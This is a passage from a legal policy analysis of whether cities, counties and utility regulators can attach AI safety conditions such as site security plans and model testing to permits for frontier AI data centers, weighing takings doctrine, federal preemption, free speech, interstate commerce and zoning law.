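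A developer could also raise the major questions doctrine against a federal agency, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic and political significance. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down President Trump's tariffs under an emergency powers law, Chief Justice Roberts reviewed earlier examples. The Environmental Protection Agency could not use its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" to force a national shift away from coal. A power to ensure safe working conditions did not support a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, and a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not allow the cancellation of $430 billion in debt.

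Only two other justices joined that part of the tariff opinion. Three more agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought ordinary interpretation was enough to show it. The split offers a domestic regulator little reassurance, because the main dissent, which three justices supported, argued for a foreign affairs exception that would not help an agency regulating a data center in Ohio.

The doctrine is most likely to come up when an agency uses vague wording in an old statute to do something new to a whole industry. A challenge based on it would be much stronger against a Corps policy that every data center needing a permit must submit its models for testing than against one security term in one wetlands permit. Nobody has used the Clean Water Act for that purpose, and at Epoch AI's cost estimate, the policy would affect about $300 billion of investment for every ten gigawatts it covered.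 The doctrine concerns federal statutes, though a state court could choose to take a similar approach to a state statute.

### Nexus and proportion

An agency with clear authority over a project still cannot use the permit to obtain something unrelated. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. An owner who badly needs a permit may give up property without payment, so in four cases the Supreme Court developed a test for permit conditions.

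In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to build a house by the beach. The commission would approve it only if they let the public walk across their land along the shore. It said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the shore would not restore that view. The Supreme Court held that the condition lacked an "essential nexus" to the problem and was therefore a taking without compensation.

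*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much an agency can demand. An Oregon city required a store owner to give up land for flood control and a pedestrian and bicycle path as a condition of expanding her store. The city had not shown that trips to and from the larger store justified the path, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The Supreme Court required "rough proportionality" between a demand and the project's impact. An agency must make some effort to quantify its findings and cannot rely on conclusory statements, though it does not have to produce an exact equation, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

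In *Koontz*, the Supreme Court extended the test to demands for payment and held that an agency cannot avoid it by denying the permit when the applicant refuses to pay. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his 14.9-acre property in Florida, much of it wetland, and offered to protect the rest from development. The water district considered this inadequate and told him either to reduce the project to one acre or to pay contractors to improve public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit.

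The Court also rejected the argument, which would appeal to many city councils, that a body free to refuse a project must be free to approve it on any terms. But an agency that offers the applicant at least one lawful alternative has not imposed an unconstitutional condition. A city that wants money for extra policing could therefore let the developer choose between paying and hiring its own guards.

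The fourth case, *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), was about a $23,420 traffic fee that a California county charged a man who wanted to put a small prefabricated house on his land. The county had taken the figure from a fee schedule adopted by its elected board. State courts had held that the test did not apply to fees set by legislation, and the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A city council therefore cannot avoid the test by putting its demand in an ordinance that covers all data centers.

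The Court left open how closely a general fee schedule must match each project. When the case went back to California, an appeals court upheld the fee based on traffic studies, growth projections and estimates of trips for each type of development. Hodges (2026) reports in *Sheetz after Sheetz* that the state supreme court then made that ruling non-precedential and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case again. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which supported Sheetz, published the paper. The county stresses in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the appeals court applied both parts of the test and found that the county had met its burden.

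### Whether the test covers a duty to test models

All four cases concern demands for land or money. A duty to guard a building or test a model is a demand about conduct, and none of the four decided whether the same test applies to it. The best guidance is in *Koontz*, where the Court wrote that a claim of this kind depends on showing that the government could not constitutionally have ordered the applicant to do the same thing directly. Justice Sotomayor repeated the point in *Sheetz*, in an opinion joined by Justice Jackson, writing that the test applies only if the demand would have been a compensable taking outside the permit process.

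If a state ordered every AI developer to have its models tested, courts would probably treat the order as ordinary business regulation, like a rule that carmakers must crash-test their cars. Such rules cost money but do not usually take property. A testing condition in a permit would then fall outside *Nollan* and *Dolan*.

A developer could answer that *A Look at Koontz V. St. Johns River Water Management District* defines an exaction, the legal term for such a demand, broadly enough to include a promise to do something or to provide services. The developer could add that the California appeals court refused to exempt the traffic fee when the county relied on Sotomayor's argument, as the law firm Nossaman reports in *Sheetz Loses Again*. But a definition in an article does not bind a court, and the traffic fee case was still about money.

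A testing condition could still fall under the takings test, depending on its details. If the developer had to hand over its weights, it could argue that the city was taking trade secrets, which courts can treat as property. If evaluators had to enter the building, the condition would affect the owner's right to exclude people. The Supreme Court said in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that a permit condition allowing reasonable health and safety inspections should pass the test without difficulty, but a city would have to show that an AI evaluation was that kind of inspection. If the developer had to pay into a city testing fund, *Koontz* would apply directly. A safer draft would let the developer keep the weights on its own machines, hire an evaluator from an approved list, and give that evaluator remote access to run tests.

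Even where *Nollan* and *Dolan* don't apply, the agency needs a link between the condition and the project. State zoning law commonly requires conditions to relate to the effects of the land use. A restriction on use can also become a taking if it removes too much of the property's value or defeats the expectations the owner relied on when investing. A two-week test is unlikely to be a taking, but a ban on large training runs might be one if the agency imposed it after a company had spent $15 billion on a campus designed for them.

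### Evidence and reasons

Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". The agency has to show that it considered the relevant facts and that they rationally support its decision, but it doesn't have to show that it made the best choice. States have similar rules for their own agencies, and local boards often need "substantial evidence", which means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion.

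A council member's statement that AI could be catastrophic would not meet that standard. Nor would a general report on AI risk, unless someone connected it to the site. The file for a safety condition should contain:

- the applicant's account of what it will run at the site and who will control it;
- evidence of a specific harm, from someone qualified to give it;
- an explanation of how the condition would reduce that harm, and by how much if anyone can estimate it;
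- the cost to the developer, and any cheaper option the agency considered;
- replies to the developer's main objections; and
- written findings, adopted by the body that makes the decision.

The agency has to assemble this material before it decides. Courts usually judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a city cannot make up for insufficient evidence by hiring an AI expert after the developer sues.

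Failing to make required findings can be expensive. In another case about El Dorado County's traffic fees, state law required the county to make findings every five years in order to keep the money. Hodges writes that the court went through roughly 1,000 pages of county material and found no sign that the county had considered those findings. The county later agreed to refund about $9.5 million.

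An agency without AI expertise could adopt a published security standard and explain why it suits the site, or commission an independent assessment and let the developer respond. The agency still has to make the decision itself. If the condition leaves everything to an outside evaluator, the developer may argue that the agency has given away a power that the legislature gave only to the agency.

### The broad and narrow readings of agency power

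The best argument for broad power is that legislatures choose open-ended words because they cannot foresee every hazard. Even in *NAACP v. FPC*, the Supreme Court accepted that the power commission could consider conservation, environmental and antitrust questions. Three years earlier, in *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC*, it had required the commission to consider the effect on competition before approving a utility's bond issue, although other agencies enforced the antitrust laws. On this view, a regulator that enables a dangerous activity may consider the danger, even if the subject is outside its usual work.

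Land-use law also supports the argument. If a government can refuse a building permit for a legitimate police-power purpose, it can attach conditions that serve the same purpose, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Sheetz*. A city can refuse an explosives factory near homes, so it can also approve one with safety rules. Local governments have also applied safety rules to research. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, added local requirements to the federal guidelines for laboratories that worked with recombinant DNA. A supporter of safety conditions could describe a frontier AI data center as a new kind of hazardous facility. The council would not need to understand every detail of the hazard, provided it relied on people who did.

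The narrow reading also has good support. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory reaches the neighbors first, which is not true of a model released over the internet. In *NAACP v. FPC*, Chief Justice Burger objected that the proposed rule would add a second layer of federal regulation when Congress had already assigned the subject to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A developer could make the same objection in a state with a frontier AI law. California's law bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Where no such law exists, the developer would argue that legislators considered AI and chose not to license it, and the city would respond that no one else is regulating the risk.

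Courts will probably adopt the narrow reading for most utility commissions and water agencies, because those agencies' statutes name particular concerns. They are most likely to accept the broad reading for a city with home rule, when the condition addresses dangers to people near the site.

### Two conditions on the 500-megawatt campus

Suppose the city in the 500-megawatt example has home rule and requires a conditional use permit. The council considers two conditions. One requires a site-security plan covering guards, access to the buildings and fuel stores, and the networks that control the turbines and cooling, with a yearly check by an independent assessor. The other requires the developer to submit every model trained at the campus for outside testing before release.

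The security plan serves an ordinary zoning purpose. An intruder could start a fire, damage the turbines or draw police and firefighters into a dangerous building. A home-rule city with power to set terms for the site can normally require precautions against those events, but a Texas county without zoning power probably could not.

The plan requires conduct rather than land or money, so *Nollan* and *Dolan* probably do not apply. They would apply if the city also charged for policing. If the police department expected 300 extra calls a year at $400 each, an annual payment of $120,000 would be roughly proportional, but a $2 million contribution to a city AI office would not be. The council could use as evidence a report from the police and fire chiefs, a comparison with similar sites and the assessor's advice. With that record, the plan should pass all four tests.

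A clause on protecting model weights is harder to defend. The ordinary plan already gives the weights some protection, because locked server halls and controlled networks protect them as well as the neighbors. If the clause required defenses against the most capable foreign intelligence services, the developer could argue that the extra cost had little to do with local safety. The council should put the clause in a separate paragraph and state that the rest of the permit survives if a court strikes the clause out. Members should also be careful at the hearing, because a remark that the real aim is to slow down AI would help the developer argue that the stated reasons were a pretext.

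The testing condition probably fails the purpose test, because it concerns what a model might do after release, and that danger would be the same if the developer had trained the model in another state. The condition may also exceed the agency's delegated power, because a power to regulate the use of land does not obviously cover what is made there. A zoning board can limit the noise from a car factory, but it would not normally decide whether the cars are safe to drive.

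Whether the condition has a sufficient nexus would depend on how it is drafted. Remote testing probably avoids *Nollan* and *Dolan*, but the condition would probably fail any state rule that ties permit terms to the effects of the land use. The council might find good research on the dangers of advanced models, but it would also need evidence that testing at this campus would reduce those dangers. That would be difficult to show, particularly if the developer could release a model regardless of the result.

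A utility commission would reach much the same results on different grounds. It could justify requiring security for the control network as protection for the grid, subject to the utility's duty to serve its customers. To require general model testing, it would have to show an effect on rates or reliability, and *NAACP v. FPC* suggests that speculative costs would not be enough.

A city would be more likely to have the power to impose a narrower testing condition. If the developer plans to let an AI system operate the turbines, cooling or power switches, the city could require an independent test of that system before it takes control. A failure could cause a fire or a sudden loss of 500 MW, so the test would concern the site itself. But the condition would cover the model only in that role, which leaves out most of what worries people about frontier AI. To address those other worries, a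 city would need a state statute that makes the risks of AI models a ground for land-use decisions and lets cities require testing. Such a statute would largely solve the problems of purpose and delegation, but the council would still need evidence, and federal law could override the condition.

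## Conflict with federal law and the Constitution

A court can strike down a safety condition even when state law clearly allows a city to impose it. The Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law, and courts treat a city's ordinance or permit term much like a state statute. Even if Congress has passed no law on the subject, a condition can fail because it restricts speech or burdens trade between states.

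### How federal law displaces local rules

Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state and local laws it displaces. Lawyers then argue mostly about the wording. Courts infer field preemption, even without such a clause, when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules. A state rule in that field is invalid even if it agrees with the federal ones.

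A local rule also fails if it conflicts with federal law. Sometimes a company cannot obey both, for example if a city orders it to publish test results that a federal rule requires it to keep secret. More often, the local rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, which is the test the U.S. Supreme Court takes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress had given the president flexible control over sanctions on Burma, and the Court held that the state's stricter rule undermined that control. A city that barred data center tenants with ties to China, beyond what federal sanctions require, could be challenged on the same ground.

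### California's nuclear moratorium

The closest precedent for a dispute over AI data centers is nuclear power, where Congress divided authority over plants between the federal government and the states. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government regulates radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a plant, where it can be built and what its customers pay.

In 1976, California stopped certifying new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Utilities sued, arguing that the moratorium was really a safety regulation. In *PG&E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent. California had argued that nuclear power was an unpredictable investment because, without a disposal site, used fuel could fill a plant's storage and force it to close. The Court accepted this as an economic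 reason for the moratorium and declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because a state that wanted to stop nuclear plants could have refused them one at a time on economic grounds.

The Court wrote that a moratorium based on safety concerns would have fallen within the field reserved for federal regulation, and that a state could not regulate how a nuclear plant is built or run in order to make it safer. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, disagreed in part. He thought a state could ban nuclear plants over safety concerns, since refusing to have a plant is different from setting safety rules for one.

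### Whether courts may look into motive

Motive was again at issue in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine a large uranium deposit on private land in Virginia, which had banned uranium mining for decades. Federal law covers the milling of the ore and the radioactive waste that milling leaves, but not mining on private land. The company argued that the state had banned mining out of concern about milling and waste, and that the ban was therefore in effect a safety regulation.

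The Court upheld the ban six to three, but the justices split into three groups of three, as Ebner (2019) describes in *Virginia Uranium Reveals Justices’ Differing Views about the Role of Legislative Intent*. Justice Gorsuch, with Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, wanted courts to read the state's law without examining the motives behind it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) quotes his warning that federal courts would otherwise have to take depositions from legislators and governors. Justice Ginsburg, with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that the ban could stand but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive went well beyond what the case required. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Breyer and Alito, would have struck the ban down because, in their view, a state may not use its remaining powers to regulate a subject it has lost authority over. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) expected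 further disagreement over the motives of executive officials as well as legislators, an issue that a permit decision could raise.

Suppose the council in the 500-megawatt example refuses to rezone the farmland. Its resolution cites the strain on the grid and water system, but most members voted no because they fear advanced AI. As of December 2026, their motive does not create a preemption problem, because no federal statute reserves AI safety to the federal government the way the Atomic Energy Act reserves nuclear safety. The developer could still cite that motive under state law as evidence that the council's stated reasons were a pretext.

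If Congress did reserve the subject, the 1983 decision would help the council, provided that the evidence on power and water was real. But a court might still consider the council's motive. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that gave the legislature a say over whether a nuclear plant could keep running. The court relied on the legislative record, which showed lawmakers looking for words to replace "safety". The lead opinion in the later *Virginia Uranium* case rejected this kind of inquiry into motive, but only three justices joined that part of the reasoning.

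Justice Gorsuch's practical objection is also weaker for a local permit. A council usually decides on one applicant after a recorded hearing, and often must adopt written findings. A judge could read the record and any findings without calling a council member as a witness.

The nuclear cases also suggest that a federal AI statute could leave a city freer to refuse a data center than to approve it with an AI safety condition. California could keep nuclear plants out, but it could not have approved one and then set its own reactor safety standards. Similarly, a city that had lost the power to require model testing at a data center might still lawfully reject the project because of its water use. A model-testing condition regulates AI on its face, so a court would not have to consider the city council's motive.

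### Why the December 2025 order does not preempt anything

By December 2025, Congress had failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 3 required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. Section 5 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund and required agencies to consider similar terms for other grants. Other sections required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard.

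An executive order cannot displace a state law or a city's permit by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is none of these, so it must rest on a statute or a constitutional power. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow the memorandum, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president power to impose that duty. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress gave the agency.

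Executive Order 14365 also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government and that officials must carry it out consistently with existing law. It therefore gives the Justice Department a reason to sue but does not add to the law a judge would apply. The federal government's choice to rely on voluntary testing does not forbid local requirements either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not prevent a state-law suit over a missing guard.

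Under the policy statement the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026, federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent of any conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's position may be too broad, since agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but a policy statement doesn't have the legal force of a regulation.

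A lawsuit can still lead a state to change its law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. A small city has less money than Colorado to defend a similar lawsuit.

The order gives state laws on data centers only narrow protection. Section 8 told White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress that would not preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". This exception limits only the proposal. The litigation task force in Section 3 and the funding terms in Section 5 have no such exception, so the Justice Department could still challenge a safety condition. Because the exception does not cover general permitting reforms, the White House could still ask Congress for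 a law that speeds up or restricts local permits in general.

### What the proposals in Congress would do to permits

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It would preserve state zoning laws used "to determine the placement of AI infrastructure", generally applicable laws, and rules on a state's own use of AI. But it would forbid states to regulate AI development, which it describes as "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

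A decision to keep a campus 500 feet from the nearest house is plainly about placement. A term that requires the developer to test a model regulates AI development, not placement, so a court applying this language would probably class it as AI law even though it appears in a zoning permit. The framework does not mention state power, water or air permits, but ordinary conditions in them would usually qualify as laws of general applicability.

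In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would preempt any state or local law or regulation specifically aimed at the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. The section would exempt general laws, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI, and it would expire three years after enactment. Unlike the March framework, the summary lists no exemption for zoning. Democrats on the House Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

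The draft's definition of development covers everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would probably look at what a state law does rather than how its drafters labeled it. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Bullock's reading is a prediction, because no existing statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating".

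If he is right, a city could not save a testing condition by calling it a land-use term. The counterargument that a condition in a single permit is neither a law nor a regulation looks weak, because the condition gets its force from the zoning ordinance. Accepting that counterargument would also let any city avoid the statute by putting its AI rules into permits.

The FRONTIER Act, the July bill from the same sponsors, is narrower than the June draft, though *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from that draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, Section 9 would bar states and their political subdivisions, which include cities and counties, from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident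 reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and state procurement rules.

The table applies both texts to the conditions a city might put in a permit. No court has interpreted either text, so the entries are predictions.

| Condition | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name the operator and tenants | Probably survives | Probably survives |
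| Secure the buildings and control networks | Survives | Survives |
| Protect model weights | Uncertain | Duty may survive, but an outside audit of it may not |
| Report AI safety incidents | Uncertain, and weakest for incidents during training | Probably fails |
| Test models before release | Fails | Probably fails |
| Cap the size of training runs | Fails | Outside the express clause, but open to a conflict argument |
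| Test an AI system that will run the turbines or cooling | Probably survives as a rule on use | Probably survives as a rule on use |

The FRONTIER Act's express preemption clause would stop a city from asking for a copy of an incident report, one of the mildest conditions, but it does not mention limits on training, the most intrusive. A developer challenging a local training cap would have to argue that the cap is an obstacle to the federal scheme. Section 8 would give that argument some support. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, with time limits and a right to a hearing, while a permanent local cap would have none of those protections.

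A condition has the best chance of surviving under either text if it applies to every large industrial site, whatever the site produces. For example, a city could require a security plan from any facility that draws more than 100 MW, so a chemical plant and a data center would have the same duty. The clauses on AI models should be separate in any case, and they also need a provision that suspends them for as long as federal law displaces them. If Congress passed the three-year version, those clauses could then take effect again when it expired.

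None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and the current one may change to allow more local conditions. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Under floor preemption, a testing condition stricter than the federal rule might survive. But someone would have to decide what counts as more protective, and a developer could argue that the exception covers state laws, not terms set by a city council.

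### Free speech

The First Amendment restrains cities as well as Congress, but it does not prevent most safety conditions, because a rule about fences or network access regulates conduct rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookstore used for prostitution, because the law targeted prostitution and had nothing to do with books. A city could likewise halt work at a data center for a fire hazard, even if the hardware inside was producing text.

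The First Amendment objection becomes serious when a condition restricts what a model may learn or produce. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's output was speech. A developer would answer that people write the training objectives and choose the data, and that users have a right to receive the result. It could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech.

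If a court agreed with the developer, how closely it examined the condition would depend on the condition's wording. A ban on answers that criticize the city would almost certainly fail. A ban on training with certain biological data is also based on content, so the city would probably have to show that the ban was narrow and served a compelling interest. Preventing the spread of instructions for a biological weapon is such an interest, but the city would still need evidence that a ban at one campus would serve it.

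A cap on computing power is content-neutral and would face an easier test. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the city needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. The developer's best precedent is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, but the exemption was so large that only a few publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press. A cap that applied only to companies training large language models would be open to a similar attack, but a limit on electricity for every large customer would not.

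Requiring a developer to test a model and show the results to an evaluator does not stop it from publishing anything, but requiring the city's approval before release starts to look like a license to speak. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide who could put newspaper boxes on public property and add any terms he thought necessary. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement because it let an official favor some speakers over others without giving a reason anyone could check. The Court thought ordinary building permits rarely pose this danger, though they might when an unpopular newspaper wants to build a plant. Many people would see an AI company as being in the same position as that newspaper, so a city should write down the standard for passing a test and set a deadline for the decision.

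Reporting duties can be challenged as compelled speech. Governments can usually require a business to disclose plain facts, such as when its model weights were stolen, but have more difficulty requiring it to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A condition that requires a developer to publish its views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe is closer to that law than to a duty to report a theft. Executive Order 14365 told the Commerce Department to look for state laws open to this objection, so the Justice Department would probably raise it.

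A city cannot avoid these limits by offering a benefit in return for the company's agreement. The main authority is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Supreme Court held that Congress may choose which activities it pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. The condition failed because a group that adopted the policy to get federal money could not then contradict it when spending its own.

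If the city in the 500-megawatt example gave the developer a tax break, it could require the company to spend part of the money on guards and network defenses at the campus, but not to declare that frontier AI threatens humanity or to support a pause in AI development. A testing requirement falls between these cases. It would regulate conduct rather than require a statement of belief, but a version that covered what the company releases from its other sites would extend further beyond the tax-break deal.

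### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states and cities may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Frontier models are sold across the country, so a developer could argue that a city that delays a model's release is regulating sales to customers in the other 49 states.

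*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument much harder. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures. The state buys about 13 percent of the country's pork but produces almost none, so nearly all the cost of new barns fell on farmers elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that, in practice, control business in other states. A permit condition on a campus inside the city limits has a stronger local connection than the pork law did.

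The pork producers also asked the Court to weigh the law's burden against its local benefits, under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). They lost by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought judges could not compare animal welfare with money, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden. Six justices accepted some form of the balancing test, so a developer can still use it to challenge a condition. A site-security plan would pass easily, because it costs little compared with a $15 billion campus and protects people nearby. A condition that delays a national product for three months would be more vulnerable if the city could show hardly any benefit to its residents. Courts seldom strike down a rule on this ground, though, when it treats local and outside businesses alike.

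A condition that favors local firms is much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In *C & A Carbone v. Clarkstown* (1994), a New York town required all its solid waste to pass through one local transfer station, and the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against outside businesses. A city that required the developer to hire an in-state evaluator would have the same problem, so it should accept any qualified evaluator.

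The condition should also apply only to models trained or run at the campus. The pork decision left room to challenge a law that directly regulates out-of-state dealings that have no connection to the state. A permit that required the developer to test every model it trains, wherever it trains them, would come close to this, because the city would be setting rules for a data center in another state whose only link to the campus is that the same company owns both.

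## Zoning and local land-use permits

A city that wants to attach a safety condition to a land-use permit should start with its zoning code, before any developer applies. The code determines whether the council votes on a data center, and in some states it limits what the council can ask for.

### From the zoning code to the appeal

A zoning code lists the uses that each district allows. If the code does not mention data centers, staff may treat one like a warehouse and approve it by right. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to slow data center construction, advises cities to define data centers as a separate use and require a conditional use permit for each one. McIntosh County, Georgia, adopted a similar rule with mandatory public hearings in November 2026, as Vimalanathan reported in *McIntosh County mandates special use permits for potential data centers* (2026). Boulder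 County, Colorado, approved strict limits for its unincorporated land the same month, according to BizWest's *Boulder County OKs new data-center regs* (2026).

A city can also write its rule for a broader class, such as "high-impact facilities". Developers then cannot complain of being singled out, but the AI Now Institute warns that other manufacturers may also oppose the rule. For a safety condition, the broader class is probably worth the extra opposition, because it also helps protect the rule from federal preemption.

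The code should also state the grounds for conditions. In Connecticut, a condition on a special permit is void unless the zoning regulations authorize it. Other states give local boards more freedom, but a sentence in the code allowing security requirements for large facilities would help anywhere. A council that adds this sentence after an application arrives risks a dispute over which version of the code applies.

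A rezoning is a legislative decision, so the council has wide discretion and courts usually defer to it. Many states let the council attach conditions or accept written offers from the developer. But a procedural mistake can undo the decision. A judge overturned the rezoning for 37 proposed data centers near a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county had not made available the plans mentioned in its public notices. A city should therefore publish the text of a proposed safety condition with the notice of the hearing.

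A conditional use permit works more like a court case. Staff write a report, and the board hears evidence and decides whether the project meets standards in the code. Uinta County, Wyoming, used this kind of permit to approve a data center for Prometheus Hyperscale (Manchester, *Uinta County data center moves forward*, 2026), and Iron County, Utah, used one to approve a 640-acre project (Martin, *Iron County approves conditional permit for data center*, 2026). Utah requires a county to approve a conditional use if reasonable conditions can deal with its expected harms, so the county has much less leverage than a council that is free to refuse.

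The board then adopts findings that tie each condition to a local harm. To support requiring a fence and guards, for example, it might find that an intruder could reach the fuel tanks and start a fire that spreads to nearby homes.

The developer or an affected neighbor can appeal to a court, in some places after first going to a local appeals board. The deadline is often about 30 days. The court reviews the board's record and can uphold the condition, strike it or send the case back. In many states, a developer that accepts a permit and builds under it may lose the chance to challenge its terms.

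When elected officials reject a data center expansion, staff may still be able to approve other buildings on the site. In Palm Beach County, Florida, staff approved nearly 700,000 square feet of data center space at a property called Project Tango after commissioners had rejected its expansion, according to Hoffman's *Palm Beach County said no to Project Tango expansion* (2026). If a city attaches its safety condition only to an expansion, the condition will not apply to buildings that staff can approve on their own.

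### What local rules require, and where AI Now puts AI harms

The ordinances that the AI Now Institute collects mostly regulate where data centers can be built and how they affect their surroundings. Tempe, Arizona, requires data centers to be at least 500 feet from homes. Atlanta bans them within half a mile of major transit stops and will not reconsider a rejected application for 24 months. Prince William County requires developers to hide mechanical equipment.

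Some local rules could conflict with a safety condition. Prince William County forbids chain-link and barbed-wire fences around data centers, so a security plan there would need another kind of barrier. Tucson, Arizona, makes all documents about a data center project public 90 days before any public meeting. A detailed security plan should not be made public, so the city would have to ask for a short summary at the hearing stage and inspect the full plan later.

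The AI Now Institute recommends that permits include binding conditions on water, energy, noise, jobs and local hiring, along with regular public reports and a study of environmental effects and displacement. None of these measures concerns the safety of the AI systems. The institute also wants applicants to name the developer, any shell companies, the operator and the financiers. It treats "end users", such as a firm that rents computing power from Amazon's cloud, separately. For them, it recommends laws that ban harmful uses of AI and provide accountability for the technology, passed alongside the data center rules.

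The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) makes the same division. Its local chapter on protecting people from AI harms is separate from those on conditional use permits and community benefits agreements. The toolkit aims to stop or slow data centers, and the institute consulted dozens of organizers and policy experts, yet the list of permit conditions does not include AI harms.

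The institute proposes limits on what the computers may be used for only on federal land. It says that if Congress allows data centers there at all, it should require public ownership and forbid research for weapons or predictive policing, among other purposes. The government would then be setting rules for its own land and machines. A zoning board that wrote the same limits into a private developer's permit would conflict with a basic rule of zoning law.

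### Zoning covers the use of land, not the user

In *Dexter v. Town Board* (1975), New York's highest court considered a rezoning of about 12 acres for a Wegmans supermarket and other shops. The town had added a condition that the change would benefit only Wegman Enterprises. If the company dropped the project, the land would return to its old classification. The court struck the condition down because conditions must be reasonable and relate only to the real estate, without regard to who owns or occupies it. The judges acknowledged that boards often consider an applicant's reputation, but called this an error.

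At least in New York, therefore, a city cannot issue a permit that only the AI developer it trusts most may use. North Carolina courts take a similar approach. The UNC School of Government's *Can We Consider Ownership in a Zoning Decision?* cites a 1981 case in which Chapel Hill refused to let the owners of two apartment buildings convert them to condominiums. The owners won because the buildings would affect the neighborhood the same way whether residents rented or owned their units. It also cites a 1949 Idaho case in which the court held it unconstitutional for the city of Moscow to require new zoning approval whenever a pool hall or beer parlor changed hands. A clause requiring the city's consent to each new tenant of a data center would have the same defect.

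A city can more easily defend a requirement to name the tenants if it uses the names only to contact the right company and take enforcement action against it. The AI Now Institute goes further and praises commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, who refused to support a $30 billion data center without knowing which company was behind it. A North Carolina court might well have overturned a formal refusal based only on the missing name.

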